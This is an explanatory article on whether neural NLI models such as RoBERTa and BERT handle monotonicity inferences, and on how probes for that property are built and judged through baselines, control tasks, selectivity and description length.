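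Rozanova and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to label contexts such as "There is no time for x" as upward or downward monotone, which it learned to do almost perfectly, even for new contexts. They then trained it on HELP as before. Compared with training on HELP alone, the extra step raised overall accuracy on MoNLI from 96.5% to 98.1% but lowered it on MED from 77.4% to 76.4%, so learning to label monotonicity did little to improve the model's inferences.

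### Changing one feature at a time

Accuracy does not show which part of the input led to an answer. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas tested this by changing either the context or the word pair and checking whether the model's answer changed when it should. Their examples came from NLI-XY, a dataset labelled for both monotonicity and lexical relation. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) reports the experiment, and *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024) presents it in revised form.

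| Change | What stays the same | Should the answer change? | Number of changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| new context with different monotonicity | word pair | yes | 14,270 |
| new context with the same monotonicity | word pair | no | 20,910 |
| new word pair with a different relation | context | yes | 22,640 |
| new word pair with the same relation | context | no | 25,960 |

The score for each row is the share of changes after which the model gave a different answer. An ideal model would score 1 in the "yes" rows and 0 in the "no" rows. For example, "There's a cat on the pc" entails "There's a cat on the machine", but "There's a cat on the tree" doesn't entail "There's a cat on the fruit tree", so the model's answer should change when the second pair replaces the first.

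When the word pair changed, RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI changed its answer in 61% of the cases where it should have, and in 34% of the cases where the relation between the words stayed the same and the answer should have too. The model was therefore sensitive to the relation between the words, but also to the words themselves.

The same model changed its answer no more often when a context change affected the correct answer than when it did not. It and a RoBERTa trained on several more general NLI datasets were the least sensitive of the eight models to relevant context changes. Both also ranked highest for ignoring irrelevant changes, but a model that ignores context altogether will automatically do well on that measure. The 2023 version suggests that such models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more general word, whatever the context.

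The models fine-tuned on HELP were the most sensitive to relevant context changes. They also handled word pairs better, with RoBERTa's scores improving to 0.75 and 0.28. Researchers had not expected this, because they thought HELP improved only how models handle contexts. One weakness of the method is that putting words into new contexts can produce nonsense, such as "All fruit study English", and a model may change its answer because the sentence is odd.

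### Where models stand in 2025 and 2026

The most direct results for a large language model are from 2023, when She and colleagues tested OpenAI's InstructGPT on *ScoNe*, their extension of MoNLI. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 82% overall. It scored 99% without negation but only 69% when a single negation applied to the substituted word. A model that ignored negation would have scored about 66%, because negation doesn't change the right answer in four of the six conditions.

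InstructGPT did much better when the same kind of reasoning came up in a story. One story introduces Glen, who is not a fan of learning math, and stops when Glen finds out that a new school requires a calculus course. The model wrote suitable continuations for 92% of such stories without examples and 95% with them. The format of the questions may therefore have contributed as much as negation to its low *ScoNe* score.

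No comparable scores on MED, MoNLI or *ScoNe* appear to exist for the strongest current models. A related Japanese dataset, in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), includes items that replace a phrase with a more general or more specific one. More of these were added to increase the number of items whose answer is "unknown".

Recent results on negation are mixed. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences that normally hold but allow exceptions. Models that scored above 90% overall generally handled negation well, although GPT-4o models fell to chance or below on three patterns when given no examples. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passes simple negation tests that do not involve monotonicity. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on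 Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation.

Accuracy at identifying negation scope depends heavily on the output format. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave Qwen3-4B ten examples and asked it to identify the part of a sentence that a negation affects. It was right 76% of the time when it had to copy out the words, 70% when it had to put them in brackets and 33% when it had to give only the last word. When it had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1, it never got a whole sentence right. A single score from such a test is therefore weak evidence of whether the model understands scope.

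The best recent scores are for syllogisms, which can involve downward inferences. From "No reptiles have fur" and "All snakes are reptiles", it follows that no snakes have fur. This inference replaces "reptiles" with the more specific "snakes" in a downward monotone position, and the second premise states the lexical relation between the two words.

SemEval-2026 Task 11, a public competition, asked systems to judge whether syllogisms are valid. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the English dataset has 960 syllogisms, with valid and invalid arguments equally often believable. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues report in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, judged 98.4% of the English test items correctly without special tools. It scored 96.9% across several languages, and 87.0% in the multilingual version that also required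 picking out the relevant premises. When Gemini only rewrote the arguments in a standard form and a rule-based program judged them, accuracy was 100% on the tasks that asked only about validity, with an added translation step for the other languages.

Smaller models are much weaker. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) tested models with no more than 10 billion parameters on a broader set of logic problems in English, and the best fine-tuned model scored below 0.7 out of 1.

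Given its score, Gemini probably does not ignore words like "no" the way BERT did, since it would then get many syllogisms wrong. But syllogisms use only a few sentence patterns and state the relations between terms outright, so they do not test whether a model can combine its own knowledge that flowers are plants with the effect of "without", "few" or two nested negations.

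## How is a probe for monotonicity built, and when does its score mean anything?

Training a probe to predict "upward" or "downward" from a model's hidden states is easy, but interpreting its score is harder. A probe can score well by memorising contexts, detecting the word "not", or computing monotonicity from simpler information in the hidden states.

### From labelled contexts to a trained probe

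A probe for monotonicity first needs a set of contexts with known markings. Rozanova and colleagues took both the contexts and the markings from MED and HELP, then filled the gaps with word pairs from MoNLI and a few handwritten phrases, such as "sugar" and "brown sugar". The experiments on changing one feature at a time use the resulting dataset, NLI-XY. Each word pair goes into contexts of both kinds, so the words in the gap are almost no help in predicting the marking. The entailments hold even when the sentences are odd. For example, if the premise is "I did not swim in a person", it follows that the speaker has not swum in an Irishman either.

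The researchers next choose the probe's input, in this case the concatenated final-layer vectors of the two substituted words. They freeze the model's weights and train only the probe. Otherwise, training could add the monotonicity marking to the vectors, and the score would describe the altered model instead of the one under study.

Rozanova and colleagues then divided the contexts and the word pairs into training and test groups before combining them into examples, so the two sets share no contexts or word pairs. Otherwise, if "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast" occurred in both sets with different foods in the gap, a probe could memorise the context's label during training and reuse it in the test. They used only 2,894 examples for training and 5,356 for testing, because high accuracy after little training is better evidence that the information is easy to extract. They used a third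 set of 2,436 examples to choose settings.

The test set is effectively smaller than its number of examples suggests, because examples that share a context tend to be right or wrong together. With 100 test contexts, each used in the same number of examples, a probe that guessed at random once per context would score above 60% or below 40% about one time in twenty, no matter how many word pairs were tested in each context.

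The simplest probe is linear. For a vector **h**, it computes

p(label | **h**) = softmax(W**h** + **b**)

where W has one row of weights per label, and softmax converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This amounts to drawing one flat boundary through the space of vectors. A probe with one hidden layer first builds new features from the vector:

p(label | **h**) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁**h** + **b₁**) + **b₂**)

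The function g replaces negative numbers with zero, so the boundaries between labels can bend. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct training labels as probable as possible.

Two concatenated hidden states from RoBERTa-large have 2,048 entries, so a linear probe on them has 4,098 parameters. A probe with 1,000 hidden units has about two million. Both have more parameters than NLI-XY has training examples, so even the linear probe could memorise some of the examples.

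### What should the score beat?

In NLI-XY's test set, 2,708 of the 5,356 examples are upward monotone, so the lowest baseline for a probe is the 50.6% it would score by always outputting "upward".

A second baseline gives each word the same vector in every sentence. *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models* uses random vectors and three kinds of pretrained word vectors (fastText, GloVe and Word2Vec). These make a strong baseline there because the probe labels every token, and the marking of some words, such as "any", can largely be predicted from the word alone. On NLI-XY the same baseline is nearly useless because the words in the gap are uninformative by design. Beating it there shows only that the model's vectors contain some information about the rest of the sentence.

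An untrained network is often a strong baseline. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% on a network with random weights that read the same word vectors. Very little of the score came from what ELMo had learned about combining words.

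For monotonicity, the hardest baseline to beat is a classifier that is given the words of the context but no hidden states. It can learn that "not" usually means "downward", so a probe that only detects "not" will not beat it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got 94.0% completely right, against 83.3% for a classifier that uses only which words occur. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the scores fell to 60.5% and 38.6%. The hidden states did contain information beyond the words, but the probe extracted it much less reliably than its first score suggested.

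### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might be a preposition everywhere. ELMo could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

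| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

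The random labels must be assigned to whatever the probe might memorise. A part-of-speech probe might memorise words, but a monotonicity probe might memorise contexts, so every occurrence of a context needs the same random label, whichever words fill the gap. If each example had its own random label, nothing learned in training would carry over to the test, and even a probe that had memorised every context would score about 50%. Rozanova and colleagues therefore give identical contexts the same label, and do the same for identical word pairs when they probe for the lexical relation.

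The following numbers are invented. Suppose we fill each of 200 contexts with 20 word pairs, then train two probes on ten of the pairs and test both on the other ten. The last column gives their accuracy on 200 new contexts.

| Probe (invented numbers) | Real labels | One random label per context | Selectivity | Real labels, new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 86% | 60% | 26 | 82% |
| one hidden layer | 91% | 88% | 3 | 70% |

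The second probe is 5 points more accurate than the linear probe but 23 points less selective. Its 91% accuracy could come entirely from recognising contexts, though low selectivity doesn't prove this, since a probe that can memorise may also have learned the real marking. The test on new contexts shows that the second probe relied heavily on recognising contexts, because its accuracy drops by 21 points, while the linear probe's drops by only 4.

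Selectivity adds no information beyond accuracy when the test set contains only new contexts, as in NLI-XY. A probe cannot have memorised random labels for contexts that were not in its training data, so its expected score on the control task is 50%, and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points. The control score is useful only if it is measured on the training examples or on new word pairs in contexts from the training data.

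High selectivity also doesn't rule out the shortcut that matters most for monotonicity. A probe that only detects "not" would score about 50% on the control task, because each context with "not" gets its own random label. The probe would therefore look highly selective. Contexts with the same operator could share a random label instead, but training on some operators and testing on another, as Jumelet and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

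### Should a probe be weak or strong?

Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that are both accurate and selective, which usually means simple ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommend the opposite. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a vector R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. We cannot compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new data, in bits, estimates an upper bound on it, because the loss equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative penalty for errors in the probe's probabilities. H(T) minus the loss therefore estimates a lower bound on the information the vector carries about the label.

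With equal numbers of upward and downward contexts, the entropy of the monotonicity label, H(T), is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.6 bits, the vectors contain at least 0.4 bits of information about monotonicity. If a larger probe reduces the loss to 0.45 bits, they contain at least 0.55. Both figures are lower bounds on the same quantity and the second is closer to it, so on this view the best probe is always the most accurate one.

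Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity itself. A lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe looked unselective because it scored 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech, but other tests indicated that it learned little by itself. High control accuracy may partly reflect how clearly the vectors identify each word.

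The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. They suspect the probe caused this mistake by detecting "plural" and "name" separately and combining them. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall, so it misrepresents ELMo less.

A serious concern with monotonicity probes is that the probe may combine the effects of nested operators itself, even if the model never does. Suppose two entries of a vector record whether each of two downward operators is present. The position is upward monotone when both entries are 0 or both are 1, and downward when they differ. No flat boundary separates these cases, so a linear probe must fail, but a probe with one hidden layer can succeed by cancelling the two reversals itself. A linear probe's success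 on nested operators is therefore better evidence that the model combines them.

Proponents of strong probes also point out an awkward consequence of their argument. If a model gives every sentence different vectors, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. For monotonicity, they contain all of it, because the text determines the marking. Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring instead how much information the vectors add to a simple baseline, which they call gain. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors beat fastText's in only 5 of 11 languages, and by less than 9%. Some estimates of gain were negative, although true gain cannot be, so even their strong probes fell short of the ideal.

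They conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, which is close to what Hewitt and Liang wanted from simple probes. This is the more useful question for monotonicity because a model's later layers, like simple probes, can extract information only in limited ways.

### Measuring how easy extraction is

One compromise is to report accuracy at many levels of complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, keep every probe that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity, and compare models by the resulting curves. For linear probes, they measure complexity by the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of W:

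‖W‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

The singular values measure how much W stretches its inputs in different directions. Adding λ‖W‖* to the training loss penalises large weights, and raising λ produces simpler probes. A probe with small weights can be confident only if the upward and downward vectors are far apart, which is a reasonable way to define "easy to extract".

The rank of W could also measure a probe's complexity, but with two labels it can only be 0, 1 or 2. The nuclear norm takes a much wider range of values, which is why the probing tool in *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) uses it for linear probes. Rozanova and colleagues used this tool to train 20 linear probes of different complexity for each property. But the norm depends on the scale of the vectors, so if one model's vectors are ten times longer than another's, the same predictions need weights only a tenth as large.

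A probe's simplicity alone is a poor guide to whether its score means anything. In *Pareto Probing*, vectors that only identified the word did better than BERT's at part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every level of probe complexity. The task was too easy, since a lookup table already scores 86% in English. On the harder task of recovering a whole sentence's grammatical structure, BERT's curve of accuracy against probe complexity was clearly better than fastText's. Monotonicity is also a good probing task because it depends on the rest of the sentence.

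The other compromise combines accuracy and effort in one number. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) describe a setting where Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each upward or downward label takes 1 bit. With one, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives it. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to send it.

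The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

length = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term measures how far the distribution of weights after training, β, has moved from one fixed beforehand, α. The second is the average code length needed to send the labels yᵢ given the vectors xᵢ.

The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price, both train the same probe on it, and they use that probe to encode the next block. They retrain after each block. In this invented example, the vectors of two models lead to equally good probes in the end:

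| Labels in block | Model A, bits per label | Model B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 800 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total length | 610 bits | 830 bits |

Model B's code is longer because the probe needs more examples to find the pattern.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the problem Hewitt and Liang raised. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, their probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). With the online code, the description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

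*Pareto Probing* objects that the variational code depends on the choice of α. A bigger problem for monotonicity, which also affects complexity curves, is that the presence of "not" is a very simple pattern, so a probe that relies on it can have a short code. These methods measure how easily a probe can predict the labels, but they don't show whether it uses monotonicity or something correlated with it.

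### Properties that are decodable but useless

Even a well-controlled probe may find information that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by building NLI training sets in which a property never varies, so it cannot help a model choose a label. From MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. They made similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

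They trained simple recurrent networks on each set and, for comparison, on equally large samples of MultiNLI in which the property did vary. They then probed the sentence vectors. These are the probes' accuracies for one of the networks, where chance is 50%:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, no pretrained word vectors | Constant, no pretrained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
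| tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probe's scores were almost the same whether or not the property was useful in training. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Without those vectors the scores fell, but they stayed above chance and were still about the same whether or not the property varied.

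In a second experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information and did the task equally well.

These were recurrent and bag-of-words networks, but the problem probably also applies to BERT-type models, which learn far more in pretraining. If a probe finds information about monotonicity in a BERT model fine-tuned for NLI, that information may have come from pretraining. Probing the same model before fine-tuning would help to show whether it did.

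### Probing large language models in 2026

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks and selectivity as the standard check. Memorisation is still common. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that, of 1,272 probes trained on large models, 591 fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of those failed almost completely on new data.

Researchers increasingly design controls around the shortcut a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning can help it recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, just as a monotonicity control does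 for all examples with the same context. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 main probes beat it. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires both a random-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. For monotonicity, the comparison with that classifier would expose a probe that only detects the word "not".

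Researchers also give more weight to transfer, meaning success on data unlike the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks transfer above ordinary test accuracy, citing the truth probes that failed on negated statements. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes are tested on types of scenario that were absent from training. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency scored 37.9% lower on unfamiliar collections of texts, apparently because they had relied on topic and language.

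Some newer probes hardly need a memorisation check. One type subtracts the average vector for one class from the average for the other, then applies the resulting direction to a different dataset without further training. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that the probe's capacity is then no longer the main concern, so the usual control tasks do not carry over unchanged. The title suggests that the wording of the prompt matters instead, so a monotonicity direction of this kind would need testing with several phrasings of the same NLI question.

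Researchers still disagree about probe size. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), probes with hidden layers outperformed every linear probe across all layers of three models. The paper warns, however, that such a gap can appear merely because the linear probe was badly fitted.

### When a probe fails

A score near chance shows only that this probe, with this training set, could not extract the marking from this vector. According to *Excess Separability*, a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the property is absent. The marking may instead be in another layer. The factual-correctness probes did best about halfway through the network, while Rozanova and colleagues probed the final layer. The training set may also be too small or contain disputed labels for words such as "few".

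Researchers can use a non-linear probe to check whether the marking is present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for small models trained on formal tasks. Where linear probes had recovered little, a probe with one hidden layer recovered no more. In one case it scored 0.525, compared with 0.560 for the linear probe. This makes a non-linear code less likely but does not rule out a more complicated one.

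A probe's failure is more informative when the next step in the model is as simple as the probe, as in the recurrent models that Jumelet and colleagues studied. It is weaker evidence in the middle of a large network, because the many non-linear layers that follow may use information the probe cannot detect.

Comparisons can also help explain a low score. If a probe can recover the lexical relation from a vector but not the monotonicity, the vector is not unreadable in general. If the same contexts and the same kind of probe give a high score for one model and a low score for another, bad labels or too little data cannot easily explain the low score. Monotonicity is probably easier to recover from the first model's vectors.

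## Do probes find monotonicity in BERT-type encoders?

Probes find some information about monotonicity in these models, but how much depends on the model's training and on which vector the probe reads. In one 2021 study, probes labeled every word in a sentence, and many did worse than probes on word vectors that don't depend on the sentence. In another 2021 study, probes labeled a single position and were right only 59% of the time for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, but 84% of the time once the model had also trained on HELP, whose examples are mostly downward. In 2023 the same group probed a different vector of the MultiNLI model, and the probe was right 75% of the time.

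### Labelling every token

Zeming Chen and Qiyue Gao set the harder task in *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained probes on five pretrained encoders to mark each token as upward, downward or neutral, where neutral covers non-monotone positions. In "Most dogs bark", for example, "dogs" is neutral and "bark" is upward. The table gives the percentage of tokens marked correctly. For the last column, Chen and Gao trained the encoders on MultiNLI before probing them and reported only the best probe's score.

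| Encoder | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer | Best probe after MultiNLI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.5 | 58.1 | 60.9 |
| BERT-large | 44.9 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 42.8 | 50.1 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 38.1 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| DeBERTa | 54.9 | 65.7 | 68.7 |

The baselines are word vectors that don't change with the sentence. The best, fastText, scored 51.9%, and random vectors scored 48.8%. Only DeBERTa beat fastText with a linear probe, but every encoder except RoBERTa-base beat it, by 3.5 to 13.8 points, when the probe had a hidden layer. Part of that improvement may come from the probe itself computing the effect of nested operators. Larger encoders did no better than smaller ones of the same family, except RoBERTa with the hidden-layer probe.

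With all five encoders, the probe did better on upward tokens than on downward or neutral ones. The answers of NLI models also favor upward monotonicity, but these encoders had not yet been trained on NLI. The probe may have done better on upward tokens because its training data contained more of them.

The same encoders did much better on most of the study's other tasks. Three of them are useful for comparison:

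- For semantic graphs, the probe classifies the link between two words, for example as connecting a concept to a modifier.
- For contradiction signatures, it marks the phrases that make two sentences contradict each other, such as "defeats Germany" and "haven't beaten anybody yet".
- For lexical alignment, it decides whether two words correspond, as "saxophone" and "instrument" do.

| Task | Best word vectors | Linear probes | Probes with one hidden layer |
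|---|---|---|---|
| semantic graphs | 71.3% | 88.9–93.4% | 89.3–92.3% |
| contradiction signatures | 42.4% | 48.4–78.5% | 91.0–92.9% |
| lexical alignment | 60.6% | 55.5–83.8% | 87.2–91.0% |
| monotonicity | 51.9% | 38.1–54.9% | 50.1–65.7% |

Contradiction signatures and lexical alignment both overlap with what natural logic requires. The researchers attribute the high scores on contradictions partly to simple negation and antonyms, which a probe can detect from vocabulary and grammar. So the vectors seem to make it fairly easy to find a negative word and to match "saxophone" with "instrument". But the probes did poorly at recovering how the negative word affects the rest of the sentence.

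Training on MultiNLI raised the monotonicity scores by only 2.6 to 9.3 points. After the same training, probes scored 76–80% on matching phrases that express the same sentiment and 80–90% on matches that need background knowledge, such as knowing that a current NBA star plays in the NBA. The researchers suggest that the encoders may be unable to learn monotonicity from this kind of training, or that MultiNLI may contain too few examples of it. The second explanation is plausible because MultiNLI has few downward inferences.

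### How strong is the negative result?

RoBERTa-large's linear score of 38.1% is about 11 points below the score for random word vectors, which encode only the identity of each word. RoBERTa's vectors almost certainly encode word identity too, so they must contain at least as much relevant information. The probe must have learned patterns from its training sentences that did not hold in the test sentences.

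The training and test sentences were quite different. The training sentences came from MED, with labels from a program called Udep2Mono. The test sentences came from a set of 56 that researchers had written and marked by hand. For each original, Chen and Gao added ten sentences with the same structure. They describe the test as challenging, with several levels of operators. One of the 56 originals is "Every dog who likes most cats was chased by at least two of them". Since there are only 56 structures, a probe that mislabels one of them gets almost 2% of the test wrong.

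Errors in the training labels probably explain less of the failure. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (Chen and Gao, 2021) describes Udep2Mono, which parses a sentence into a tree, passes markings down from the top, and flips them at words such as "no" or "refused". On the 56 hand-marked sentences, it marked 96.5% of tokens correctly, compared with 76.0% for the better of two earlier programs, and it marked 87.5% of the sentences without error.

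Numbers cause some of the remaining errors. In "A dog ate 2 rotten biscuits", the program treats "2" as "at least 2", while the human annotators took it to mean "exactly 2". The program may do worse on MED, whose sentences come from more varied sources, but it would have to do much worse to account for probe scores this low.

One of the published selectivity figures is also impossible. The linear probe on RoBERTa-large has a reported selectivity of 43.0 and an accuracy of 38.1%. Selectivity is accuracy minus the score on random labels, so the probe would have had to score −4.9% on the random labels. The figures for the other nine monotonicity probes imply random-label scores between 0.5% and 22.8%, below the 33% or so that guessing among three equally common labels would give.

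The researchers may have calculated selectivity on different data, such as sentences similar to the training ones. If so, and if the RoBERTa-large probe scored at least 33% on the random labels, it must have labeled at least 76% of the tokens in that data correctly. That is twice its published accuracy, and would mean that the probe could detect monotonicity in familiar kinds of sentences but not in the test sentences. Alternatively, the table may contain a mistake.

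The study's information-theoretic measure and its accuracy scores support opposite conclusions. The measure compares each encoder with the best word vectors and shows gains of 0.78 to 0.90 for monotonicity, or 55–63%. Taken at face value, these gains mean that the encoders' vectors contain a lot of information about monotonicity that the word vectors lack.

These gains are hard to trust, however. Lexical alignment has only two labels, so a vector can provide at most 1 bit of information about the label, yet the study reports gains of 1.14 to 1.16. This can happen because the gain is the difference between two probes' average losses. If the probe on the word vectors assigns high probability to wrong labels, its loss can exceed the label's entropy, which inflates the gain. The monotonicity gains may be too high for the same reason.

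The study is therefore good evidence that probes trained on MED sentences did not learn to read markings in a way that carried over to more complex sentences. This counts against a simple code for monotonicity that works the same way everywhere, at least in the probed vectors. It is much weaker evidence about whether those vectors contain the markings in some other form.

### One position per sentence

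In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021; it appeared at a workshop in 2022), Rozanova and colleagues gave their probes an easier task, labeling one position in each sentence as upward or downward. The models had already been trained on NLI, so the researchers could compare what a probe found in each model with how well that model drew inferences.

This small grid shows how their dataset, NLI-XY, crosses contexts with word pairs. The examples come from the group's papers.

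| Change from premise to hypothesis | "Tom is buying some flowers for ___" (upward) | "There is no time for ___" (downward) |
|---|---|---|
| brown sugar → sugar | entailment | non-entailment |
| sugar → brown sugar | non-entailment | entailment |
| computer → pomegranate | non-entailment | non-entailment |

Crossing monotonicity with the lexical relation makes them independent, so a probe cannot predict one from the other. It also makes a model's mistakes easier to interpret. A model that treats every context as upward monotone gets all the upward examples right, plus the downward examples in which neither term is more general. Going by the dataset's counts, it would score about 60% on the test examples.

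For RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, linear probes scored 59% on monotonicity. Always answering "upward" would have scored 50.6%, and since many test examples share a context, part of the 8-point difference could be due to chance. Probes for the lexical relation, which had three labels, scored 84% on the same vectors. So linear probes could extract information from these vectors, but the vectors encoded monotonicity only weakly. Chen and Gao's encoders show a similar contrast between lexical alignment and monotonicity.

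After the same network was trained on HELP, the monotonicity score rose to 84%. The contexts, word pairs and type of probe stayed the same, so the difference must come from the vectors.

HELP's training labels indicate whether one sentence entails another, not whether a context is upward or downward monotone. Training on HELP was still apparently enough to make monotonicity much easier for probes to detect. This fits Chen and Gao's suggestion that MultiNLI has too few relevant examples, and makes it less likely that encoders cannot learn monotonicity from NLI training.

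Full fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Rozanova and colleagues trained six networks to label contexts, including BERT and RoBERTa models with no NLI training, and all six reached F1 scores of about 97% or 98% on new contexts. F1 combines the share of, for example, downward contexts that a model finds with the share of its downward labels that are correct. These scores show that the networks can learn the task, but they don't show whether the vectors contained this information before fine-tuning.

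The rise from 59% to 84% needs two checks. The first is whether the model had already trained on the contexts used to test the probe, which would make the comparison unfair. This could happen because HELP supplied both the extra training data and some of the contexts in NLI-XY. The group had divided HELP into parts with no shared contexts, which makes it possible to keep the training and test contexts separate.

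Second, training on HELP teaches a model that words such as "no" and "not" matter, which could simply make those words easier to detect in the vectors. A probe that only detected negative words could not get a perfect score on NLI-XY, whose contexts also include operators such as "every", but it might still get a good one. A separate score for contexts like "Every child who bought ___ smiled", which are downward monotone without a negative word, would help to show whether the probe detects monotonicity or only negative words.

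### Why did the same model score 59% and then 75%?

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, reused the same dataset but probed the final-layer CLS vector. They chose this vector because the model's final classifier reads it, so they could alter it and see how the model's answers changed. The table gives the probes' accuracy (%) before any alteration, and the last column gives the accuracy of the models' own answers.

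| Model and training | Monotonicity | Lexical relation | Entailment label | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 75.4 | 80.4 | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI, then HELP | 87.7 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI, then labelling contexts, then HELP | 89.8 | 62.7 | 82.8 | 80.2 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 81.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 49.4 |
| BERT-base, SNLI, then HELP | 82.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 45.5 |

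The 2021 study had probed the vectors of the two substituted words instead. For three of the models, the monotonicity scores compare as follows.

| Model and training | Substituted words (2021) | CLS vector (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 59% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI, then HELP | 84% | 88% |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 73% | 81% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between the two RoBERTa models shrinks from 25 points to 12. Rozanova and colleagues write that they could detect the features in the CLS vector "to a comparable standard". That is true of the model trained on HELP, but the model trained only on MultiNLI scores 16 points higher with the CLS vector. They also describe that model's probing results as poor, which fits its 59% score better than its 75% CLS score.

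The position of the vectors could explain the difference. In the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS vector, not the vectors of the substituted words. NLI training therefore doesn't directly reward the model for keeping the marking in those word vectors, even if earlier layers computed it. Information can also end up on unexpected tokens. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, probed BERT, ELMo and GPT for facts about the surrounding words. They found every kind of information they tested spread across tokens, but the three models differed in which tokens carried which information.

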